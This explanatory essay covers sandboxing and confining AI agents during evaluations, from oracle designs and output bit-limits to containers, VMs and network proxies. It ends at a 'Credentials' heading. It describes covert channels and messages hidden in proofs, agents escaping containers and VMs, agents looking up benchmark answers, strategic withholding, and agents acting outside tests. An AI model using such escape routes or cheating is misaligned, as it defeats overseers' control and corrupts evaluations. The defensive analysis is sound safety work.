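# Test environments that confine a powerful AI while it does useful work

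## What a confined test is and why confinement has a price

A confined test is a trial of an AI system inside an environment that limits what the system can read, change or reach. AI companies run such tests on new models before release, as do outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that studies what the most advanced models can do. Confinement matters more for agents than for chatbots that only answer questions, which do harm mainly through the people who act on their answers. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through many steps on its own. Each step can change something on a computer. If that computer can reach outside networks, a test of whether the agent can break into a network may lead to a real break-in.

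The agent's actions take effect in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes its sandboxes as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud". The test harness surrounds the sandbox. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, defines a testing harness in *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) as "the controls, tooling, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure" that testers use to "manage, constrain, observe and evaluate" what a model or agent does. The harness therefore includes staff procedures as well as software. In July 2026, ASD had used the similar term "AI model harness" differently, to mean the planning and tool-using software that turns a model into an agent. Testers can put the same agent software inside a strict testing harness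 or a lax one.

### One run from start to finish

AISI publishes Inspect, a software package for building evaluations. AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect includes a small capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player searches or attacks a computer to find a hidden string of text called the flag.

The harness copies the challenge files into a sandboxed Linux machine and sends the model a prompt with the objective, the format of the flag and an instruction to explore with the available tools. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as a shell command that lists the files in a directory. The command doesn't run until the harness passes it to the sandbox. The harness then adds the result to the conversation, so the model has the list of files when it produces its next output. This loop repeats until the model submits the right flag, uses up its three attempts or reaches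 a cap of 30 messages. A scoring function then checks whether the true flag appears in the submitted answer. The harness also writes a log, which people or another model can search afterwards for refusals, faults in the environment or signs that the model recognised the test.

Testers can set limits at four places in this run.

| Place in the run | In the flag exercise | A stricter choice | A looser choice |
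|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A prompt and the challenge files | No clues about the testers or the outside world | Live web pages and messages from other agents |
| What the code can touch | One sandboxed machine | A machine with no network connection | The open internet |
| What comes out | A submitted flag and a log | An answer to a multiple-choice question | Free conversation with staff |
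| When the run stops | Three attempts or 30 messages | A halt at the first forbidden action | No cap until the agent solves the task |

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox more formally, as a tuple *S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*). *U* is the system under test, *E* the modelled environment, *B* the boundary and *C* the inputs that the experimenter controls. *M* is the monitors, *I* the means of intervening, including the means of stopping, *A* the preserved record and *R* the risk that remains despite all the others. Including *R* is a useful reminder that a sandbox can have a boundary, monitors and a stop button and still not cover every failure.

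### Tests of ability and tests of conduct

The flag exercise measures a model's capability, or what it can do, while other tests measure its propensity, or what it will do when it has a choice. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which measures whether agents take unsanctioned but useful shortcuts to power or resources, uses this distinction to organise earlier work. A conduct test typically gives an agent a job and an opportunity to misbehave, then records whether it misbehaves.

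Good results on capability tests do not carry over to propensity tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that puts models under pressure with dangerous tools within reach, found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity, and more capable models were not inherently safer. The two properties also have to be modelled differently. Standard statistical models assume that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, but a tendency can be either too weak or too strong for a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes a model with two logistic curves instead of one, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies test items for it, each with a lower and an upper bound, [*b*<sub>l</sub>, *b*<sub>u</sub>], on the relevant tendency. The tendencies include risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving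 opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

The two kinds of test also need different things from a sandbox. In an ability test, the model has to perform at its best, so a missing tool or a short time limit can make the score too low. A conduct test needs the model to behave as it would in ordinary use. *Instrumental Choices* notes that models can reason about being evaluated and act differently when they do, and that a role-play scenario can leave it unclear whether the model showed its own tendency or was playing a part. An obviously fake network might leave an ability score unaffected but ruin a conduct test. In practice the two kinds of test can overlap, since an ability test can produce evidence about conduct that nobody set out to collect, as one of AISI's did in July 2026.

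Testers also switch safeguards off to measure ability. Companies usually release models with filters that block dangerous requests. If a filter stops a model from writing attack code, the score reflects the filter, and the developer still does not know how capable the model is or how strong the filter has to be. Anthropic gives this reason in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where it describes the goal as "to measure what the underlying model can do". According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its testers want conditions that match what a capable human attacker could do, and developers let the institute, as a trusted partner, disable their filters.

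Tests run with "safeguards off" differ in which safeguards are removed. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed, the company had removed the filters and the usual monitoring for misuse, but the models kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. In either case, the sandbox has to provide protection that the filters would provide in the released product, and Anthropic concludes that testing this way is safe only with appropriate containment. ASD's guidance also covers this situation, and warns organisations against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

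### What confinement costs and what it buys

A model sealed in a machine with no network or tools, and allowed to return one word at a time, can do very little harm. But testing it this way also reveals very little, since testers can't learn whether it can attack a network without giving it one to attack. If they instead give an agent a full set of tools and an internet connection, it can download software and look up documentation as a human attacker would, which makes its score a much better measure of its ability to carry out real attacks. However, it can also write to a stranger, publish code that other people will run, or attack a company that has no part in the test. Most real tests fall somewhere between these two, and tighter confinement makes them less informative while looser confinement increases the risk of harm.

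Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, sort containment by how much it burdens researchers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly human-level ability across most mental tasks.) Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably reduces performance or makes development harder. Heavy containment severely hinders the work or the system's usefulness. Their follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), classes firewalls and virtual machines as light, constant outside supervision tested by drills as medium, and restricting a system to a few yes/no answers as heavy. They expected that researchers in a competitive race would refuse heavy measures, because anyone who adopted them would fall behind.

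Inconvenience can also weaken security. If a container is too hard to use, a researcher may break something security-critical to get around it. A design that is very strict on paper can therefore give less protection than a looser one that researchers will tolerate.

Confinement also limits the evidence a test can provide. Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. They apply the rule to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where agents or people practise attack and defence. A cyber range can produce good evidence about a break-in to an industrial control system without showing whether the break-in would move any physical machinery, no matter how many times the same test is repeated.

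Isolation does not always make a test less realistic. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) answers the objection that sandboxes sacrifice realism with the example of WebArena, a realistic and repeatable web environment that researchers host themselves. The paper treats controlled and live tests as complementary sources of evidence. The paper's answer seems right for tasks whose surroundings can be copied, but it helps less when the task depends on the whole internet or on how a particular stranger responds to an email.

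Some restrictions also make a test better, because an agent with web access may look up the answers. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a search for such cases by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge with a flag or walkthrough from the web, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. It found none among the other models it examined. Four instances are few, but in each one the test counted a web search as hacking ability.

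The effect can be larger. NIST cites work by Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers and found that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate material on the site, so the figure may overstate the effect of cheating. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates three degrees of leakage, in which a search turns up the benchmark's name, some of the question's context, or the question together with its answer. It calls a test "fundamentally invalid" in the last case.

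An agent can still find shortcuts after its network access is cut. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs in existing software, users found agents reading about the later state of the code in the project's version history, which the testers had supplied. Testers therefore need to keep answers out of the environment as well as confine the agent. This need is growing, because more capable models generally cheated more when researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating.

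### From leaky programs to AI agents

The trade-off is older than modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to its owner. Some leaks are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read. Others use covert channels, Lampson's term for channels that were not intended for communication. A program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a second program can read a message from the changes in speed. Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would stop leakage, but Lampson judged the rule "quite impractical". A supervisor could instead make the program's visible effects match a fixed specification, perhaps by slowing it down. Where that is too inefficient, Lampson's more efficient alternative was to limit how fast data can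 leak and accept the remaining leakage.

The program Lampson described had an owner who wanted the data, but later writers worried about a program clever enough to have its own reasons for getting out. The science fiction author and computer scientist Vernor Vinge thought that confinement would be "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, while others proposed oracles, systems confined to answering questions. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in conversations with people who played its gatekeepers. He persuaded some of them to let the AI out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. A few informal role-plays are weak evidence about machines, but they drew attention to the possibility that an AI could get out by persuading its operator. Babcock and colleagues conceded in 2017 that containment is not a long-term solution. They wanted to use it for testing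 systems while researchers worked on making them safe without confinement.

In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues explain why the testing itself may be unsafe. They argue that a system that has goals and recognises a test benefits from passing it, even if the system lacks the property under test. It also gains information and leverage by taking control of the test environment, and influence by copying itself to other computers. These benefits give it a reason to look for security holes.

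A program can have an incentive to escape its test environment without any malice. The paper's example is a program trained only to get a high score at *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already used bugs in a Mario game to run arbitrary code, which puts the largest number the score field can hold, 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, within reach. If the surrounding software stores scores in a wider format, a program may be able to get a still higher score by breaking out of the game console's software and into the machine running it. The paper claims that a wide range of goal systems, though not all, would create such incentives. Still, developers may have to run a dangerous test to find out whether testing is dangerous.

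A container therefore has to protect the evidence as well as the outside world. Babcock and colleagues require four things that unplugging the network cable does not provide: logs that the system cannot alter, tripwires (automatic checks that halt a run when something forbidden happens) that it cannot remove or study in detail, hardware that testers can restore to a clean state, and separation between tests running at the same time.

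The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem*, a talk version of the paper hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that developers would run all such experiments on networked computers to get their work done, with routers limiting the traffic as the likely compromise. In 2026, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI's agents found a path out of containment, tests at Anthropic and Meta had internet access by mistake, and AISI had granted internet access on purpose. In every case, the agents took unauthorised action against people or systems outside the test.

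## Limiting what the system may send out

The oldest way to get useful work from a confined AI is to seal it in and let out only a narrow answer that people can check. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control such a question-answering system, or oracle, which has no robot arms or network connection and exchanges text messages with a human gatekeeper. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes two advantages of this design. The box removes the many physical ways out that a system with access to a factory could find. People can also agree on the goal. Groups with opposed politics would want different values in an AI that acts for them, but they would all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

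The gatekeeper is the weak point. In Yudkowsky's role-plays, gatekeepers let the AI out in three of five attempts. The companion paper therefore adds further controls. Operators can reset the oracle after every run, which makes some long-term plans impossible. They can also put the same question to several different oracles that have no contact with each other, so that a lie works only if all of them tell the same one.

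Operators can also check a sample of the answers. They ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time, and choose which answers to check at random after the oracle has replied. If a thousand checked answers are all correct, the true error rate is very probably below 0.3%. This bound is good enough for ordinary mistakes but not for rare disasters. If one answer in ten thousand is harmful, a random check of a thousand will find no harmful answers nine times out of ten. The method also restricts operators to questions they could have answered themselves, so the oracle only saves them time.

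### Counting the output in bits

The companion paper also suggests limiting the oracle to three replies: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". The restriction can be measured in bits. A channel with *N* possible outputs carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of messages the system can choose from.

| What the system may send | Possible outputs | Most it can carry |
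|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One choice among 1,024 options | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Fifty such choices | 2<sup>500</sup> | 500 bits |
| A page of 3,000 characters from a set of 64 | 2<sup>18,000</sup> | 18,000 bits |

Testers can read all 1,024 options before the run and remove any that look dangerous, but they can't check every sequence of fifty choices, because there are about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup> of them. Fifty choices carry 500 bits, enough for a sentence of about 80 characters at six bits per character. At the same rate, the 3,000-character page of text can carry 36 times as much. English is predictable, so a page that has to read naturally carries much less, perhaps one bit per character, but that is still 3,000 bits, six times as much as the fifty choices.

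These figures limit how much the system can choose, but they don't measure the harm its choices could do. If the system wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether a drug is safe for everyone, that single answer could kill many people.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turn the short answer into a formal design, the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume the worst case, in which at least one possible output would lead to the system's release, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. A system that maximises reward would send that output if it could, so they let it choose only from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. If nobody can write the list in advance, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, though it is hard to see how anyone would make that estimate with confidence.

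Answers that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine testers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both are rewarded if it works. The same problem arises with a single oracle whose reward depends on several questions. The design therefore needs each reward to depend on only one answer, and it works best on problems that break into small parts that people can verify separately.

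The list also restricts what people can ask, though less than one might expect. For example, a funder may want to know which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. The funder can fund the project the oracle chooses and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The answer is short, but the funder must fund both projects and wait for the results.

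### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Restricting an oracle to a list of safe answers does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If the oracle is rewarded for naming the share that will rise most, and investors buy whatever it names, it may earn the most reward by naming a share that its announcement will push up. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes this incentive by rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads.

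Each question starts a new episode. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs: the machine hides the answer from everyone, waits until the facts are in and scores the answer automatically. In every other episode the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if not, *F* is the true value and *o* is the answer. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. One example is −(*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>. The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its prediction. It gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it earns nothing in the episodes that have readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same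 conclusion by tracing causes: the actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

This design allows long answers, but the system answers a slightly different question from the one people asked. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company made its normal profit if the prediction stayed hidden, but 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted figure if the prediction became public. A company with a normal profit of 6 and a public prediction of 6 therefore made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones.

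Scoring can also take a lot of work. If one answer in a hundred is erased, a thousand scored examples take about 100,000 questions. If an oracle predicts whether a treatment works, someone must run the trial each time an answer is erased. When an answer is erased, operators must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could then base its prediction on a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) modifies the design so that erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Both versions still need an automatic scorer that the system can't manipulate.

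### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof can be valid and still carry a hidden message. A proof checker is a program that goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows the rules. If the checker has no bugs, an accepted proof guarantees the theorem, no matter who wrote it. But suppose that at 100 places in the proof, the checker would accept any of 32 ways to write a step. The author's choice at each place can encode 5 bits, so the proof can hide a message of 500 bits.

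In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Christiano imagines a hostile genie in a bottle whose words reach the outside only through a filter. When the genie is asked for a proof, the strictest filter discards it and releases only "proved" or "not proved". Even then, the genie could send information by choosing when to answer. If it could answer in any second of a ten-minute window, the timing would carry about 9 bits, while the answer itself carries at most one. Christiano's filter therefore always reports after exactly ten minutes.

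Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes an AI that reports only whether the standard axioms of set theory prove a statement, so people learn that a theorem is true but not why. The page warns that anyone who tries to name a concrete use for such a restricted design will often find that it is either not very safe or not very useful.

Christiano tried to recover the whole proof from yes/no answers. A new genie answers each question, such as whether there is a proof of a given length, then whether one of that length begins with 0, then with 01, and so on. The answers identify the shortest proof the genies can find, or the alphabetically first if several are that short, so no genie can choose the proof. A more efficient version would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. But a genie could act against its own interest and withhold a proof it had found,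 to steer the search towards one that helps the other genies. After commenters raised this kind of coordination, Christiano added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

Refusal is a problem for every design of this kind. "Not proved" may mean that the statement is false, that the system failed to find a proof, or that it found one and withheld it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a later forum post, extends the idea to interactive proofs, in which a weak but reliable checker questions a powerful, untrusted prover. This would let people extract full answers, with only one acceptable version of each. The post still calls strategic refusal "a potentially fatal obstacle", because a system that chooses which questions to answer can influence what people ask next.

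### Using the system only a few times

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, proposes limiting how often people use the system. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of 1,000 uses without a catastrophe is 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 90%. Turchin compares this with a self-driving car, which makes a decision every second and must make fewer than one fatal error in about three billion decisions. Asking an oracle a few questions might bring large benefits while requiring a much lower standard of safety.

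The risk of 1 in 10,000 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through all the uses without a failure drops to 37%. The calculation also treats each use as independent, which would be wrong for a system that behaves well until it gets a good opportunity.

Turchin suggests getting more from each use, for example by asking the oracle once for the code of a narrower AI that searches for life-extending drugs. This takes fewer uses, but the oracle must be allowed to send out much more at once. A program of 2,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, can hold 480,000 bits, and someone then runs that program. Turchin doesn't expect any box to contain a superintelligence, and offers the limit as one of many layers for confining weaker systems.

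### A boxed agent with a short horizon

The designs described so far restrict a system that might gain from getting out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) instead proposes an agent designed to have nothing to gain. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for the remaining steps. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. Its rewards for that episode are already fixed by the time anything it has said can affect the outside world, so gaining power outside the room can't increase them.

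Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn how the world works, and two models may fit everything it has seen. In one, the reward is the number the operator gives. In the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter later. An agent that plans with the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a chain of events outside that changes the memory.

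The proposed solution penalises models that need a lot of working memory during an episode. A model with *ℓ* cells of this memory starts with a weight proportional to *β*<sup>*ℓ*</sup>, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is one half, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks the outside world, so the penalty favours the harmless model.

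The safety theorem needs two main assumptions. First, the true description of the world must be among the models that the agent considers. Second, every sufficiently accurate model that gives the agent a reason to meddle outside must use more memory than the true one. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent plans only with harmless models from some episode onward approaches 1 as *β* approaches zero. A separate theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes.

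The safety theorem doesn't give the number of episodes this takes or a value of *β* that is small enough. For the period before that point, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent should learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, also leaves this argument informal. The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use grew with the size of the environment, which Cohen and colleagues treat as a proof of concept. Nobody could run BoMAI as written, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

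Even a working BoMAI would have an incentive to withhold urgent warnings, because it loses the rest of its reward if an answer sends the operator running out of the room. Testers can build the room, but they usually receive a finished model, so they also can't assume that the model's goals are limited to the current episode.

### Readers and hidden channels

BoMAI earns reward when its answer convinces the operator, whether or not the answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can learn from a bad answer and, in the next episode, might ask for the best argument against a new proposal. Their reasoning holds only if bad answers are harmless. An operator who leaves the room with a persuasive but faulty plan may carry it out before anyone finds the fault.

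Every text channel has this weakness, because its output acts through the people who read it. Even without asking to be released, an oracle that answers every question truthfully could push its readers in some direction through what it chooses to mention. Shorter answers reduce the room for this but don't remove it. Babcock and colleagues conclude that people should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence, and that above a still higher level they should handle even its log files with great care.

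A count of bits also covers only the channels that the designers know about, so a system limited to one-bit answers can still send out more if its machine is not properly sealed. As in Lampson's example, a program could signal by changing the load on a shared machine. Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* adds that all computation gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and that it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. Babcock and colleagues mention radio interference, deleted files that remain on a disk and information that survives from one test to the next. An output that testers have approved can also have a second use, as when a picture hides a message.

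### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. The argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. A problem that no program can solve in every case is called undecidable.

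Suppose a program, Harm(*R*, *D*), could always correctly report whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could build a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if *T* stops, so running Harm on it would reveal whether *T* stops. Since no program can reveal this in every case, Harm can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

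The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A sealed box that lets nothing out fails this definition because it blocks harmless actions too. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter but not isolation. The proof even relies on isolation. It assumes that *T* can't hurt anyone while it runs, because a Turing machine, the abstract computer in Turing's result, has no contact with the outside world.

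A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove safe and refuse all others. It will refuse some harmless programs, but it doesn't have to determine the safety of every program. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard of good behaviour. They point out that provably aligned systems can still be built from a finite set of proven operations, and they want every such system to stop after a finite number of steps. Time limits help in a similar way. Testers can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour, though this doesn't show how its output will affect a reader.

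Undecidable problems often have solvable cases. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of busy beavers, small abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. They reported that nobody knew whether about 40 five-state machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although no method works for machines of every size.

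Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks could bring the error rate as low as one likes, though never to zero, and that formal verification works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. Their better objection is a practical one: a system that helps with epidemics or climate change needs rich information about the world and the freedom to run complex programs, and current methods of proof can't cover such a system. That seems right, and it means that refusing whatever nobody can check would today exclude the systems that most need testing.

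Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that people can at best build "Safer AI", and that this is not safe enough when human extinction is at stake. That may be a good reason not to build a superintelligence, but it has less bearing on whether testers can confine a particular model for an afternoon. That depends on how good the test environment is and what they let the model send out.

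### Why agents don't fit through a narrow channel

A channel of a few multiple-choice answers is heavy containment, in the terms of Babcock and colleagues, even for a system that only answers questions. Limiting output is harder for agents. An oracle can do its work internally and send one answer at the end, but an agent has to choose each command based on the result of the last. A run of 500 commands, at 80 characters each, can carry 240,000 bits, 480 times as much as the fifty multiple-choice answers. Nobody can list the safe commands in advance, because the right one depends on the results of earlier ones.

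Limiting the number of uses works no better. Turchin counts each move by a chess program, or each command to a household robot, as one use. By that count, a test with 200 tasks of 500 steps each has 100,000 uses. If each use carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of finishing the test without one would be about 1 in 22,000. The risk from a single shell command is surely far lower, but testers would have to show that it is.

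The final result of such a test can still be very small. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the harness could release a single bit showing whether the agent found the flag, but the testers would not know how the agent got that result. CAISI could identify the runs in which models had looked up answers on the web only because it had more than the score. A conduct test needs a record of the run even more, because the agent's behaviour along the way is the result. But people who read that record are again reading a long text written partly by the system.

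The harness also has to run the agent's commands, because otherwise the test can't measure what the agent can do over several hours of work. These commands change files, start programs and may open connections long before anyone sees a final answer. A filter on that answer can't undo these effects, so the protection has to come from the machine that runs the commands.

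## Isolating the code that the system runs

An agent's commands run on a real computer, so testers put several layers of protection between that computer and everything else. In August 2025 AISI released a set of these layers for Inspect. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, earlier sandboxes were too limited for testing agents. Some, for example, could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. With AISI's help, CAISI has adopted the toolkit's sandboxes, as have METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI models.

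AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents an agent from escaping into or damaging the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls the agent's contact with other systems, including the internet. Testers choose a level on each axis separately, so a test can combine strong host isolation with an open network. An oracle that can only answer yes or no has extreme tooling isolation. Most agent tests have to let the agent run code, so they depend mainly on host and network isolation.

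### Keeping the model outside the sandbox

In Inspect, only the agent's commands run in the sandbox, while the model and the harness run outside it. Code inside the sandbox therefore has no direct access to the model, the scoring function or the log.

Running an agent's commands on a separate machine from its software slows the work only a little, since passing a command back and forth usually takes much less time than the model needs to write it. Many agent products run both on the same machine, though, so testers have to separate them first.

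The arrangement protects only against actions taken through tools that run in the sandbox. If the command line runs there but a file editor runs on the harness's own computer, the editor's actions bypass the sandbox. The harness must also handle the sandbox's output safely, because an untrusted program may have written it. AISI warns that agents might in future use such output to attack Inspect's own code. The software developer Willison (2026) released a similar design for coding assistants in November 2026, under the name "external sandbox".

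### Containers and virtual machines

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls programs' access to memory, files and devices. A container gives a program its own view of the files and other programs on a machine, but the program still uses the host's kernel. Containers can run almost any Linux software, and they start quickly and use little memory, so testers can run many at once. Their security depends on correct settings and a host kernel without exploitable flaws. In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that frontier models could escape some containers with known flaws or faulty settings.

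A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An agent that takes over the VM's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. The extra kernel takes time to start and uses memory, so a host can run fewer VMs than containers. MicroVMs start faster and use less memory because they leave out most of the simulated hardware.

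Other designs fall in between. gVisor, which Anthropic uses for Claude's website, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host's kernel. This adds work to each request the program makes to the kernel. gVisor also blocks some kernel features, which breaks both attacks and legitimate software that need them. WebAssembly, another option in the guide to sandboxes that Willison recommends, confines code within a small runtime where most ordinary Linux tools won't work.

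AISI's toolkit covers several of these needs. Its Docker Compose option runs a group of containers and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes option starts and stops containers automatically as demand changes, which suits larger tests. For high-risk tests, the Proxmox option provides full VMs. Testers can also combine layers. In its escape tests, AISI put each container inside a hardened VM, so an agent that got out of the container was still cut off from real systems.

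In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products on one machine with their default settings. They counted how many kinds of request each product made to the host's kernel while it ran a light and a heavy program. They also checked how many of 14 kernel features linked to past attacks remained within reach.

| Product | Type | Kinds of request, light / heavy program | Risky features within reach, of 14 | How current the isolating software was |
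|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 57 / 62 | 11 | Included recent fixes |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 33 / 41 | 5 | Continuous updates |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 22 / 25 | 11 | Updates every 1–3 months |
| E2B, self-hosted | MicroVM | 13 / 13 | 7 | 399 days since the last update |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 5 / 8 | 12 | Last update in February 2025 |

The microVMs made fewer kinds of request than gVisor or the container, as expected from their design. But Arrakis, which made the fewest, left the most risky features within reach. An agent may not be able to exploit every feature it can reach, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine their measurements into a single ranking. Still, a tester can't judge a sandbox only by whether it is a virtual machine.

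Isolation also depends on keeping the software up to date. Developers of the isolating software typically had a fix ready when they announced a flaw, but some products built on that software were more than a year behind on updates. A tester who uses such a product may be confining an agent with software that has a publicly known flaw.

The comparison leaves out attacks that use unpublished flaws, which capable agents can now find. In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described an attempt to contain GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, in a VM. The model escaped so often that the tester concluded no off-the-shelf VM is enough for such an agent. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes this conclusion with approval. The tester blamed the amount of software exposed to the agent, and noted that even a simulated display adds to it. Testers can remove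 the display, but then they can't test how the agent uses graphical programs.

VMs also don't run everywhere. Willison asked a Claude model to try out a VM-based sandbox, but the model was working inside a microVM that couldn't run other VMs. It instead ran the tests on machines that the code-sharing site GitHub provides for checking software. This workaround helped, but an agent could get around a limit that its testers meant to keep in the same way.

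### Network limits

Even a perfect VM lets an agent attack a stranger's website if it has an internet connection. The simplest network limit is to have no connection, but this rules out tests that need web pages or software downloads. Testers who need some outbound access from the sandbox often send the traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards requests only to addresses on an approved list. Someone has to maintain the list, and a missing address can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise have solved.

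If an agent takes over the machine that enforces these limits, it could switch them off. Testers therefore also need limits on the whole cluster, the group of connected machines that runs the sandboxes. These still apply after an agent escapes its VM. But a cluster often serves many projects, and if one of them needs to download packages, the cluster has to let that traffic out. Testers can avoid this by giving risky tests their own cluster, but that requires more machines and maintenance.

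Both sets of limits work only if the permitted services don't pass traffic on. If an approved server will fetch any web page on request, or store files where outsiders can read them, the agent has an indirect route to the internet. Willison notes that Anthropic missed such a route in its own products, through a company service that handles files.

### Credentials

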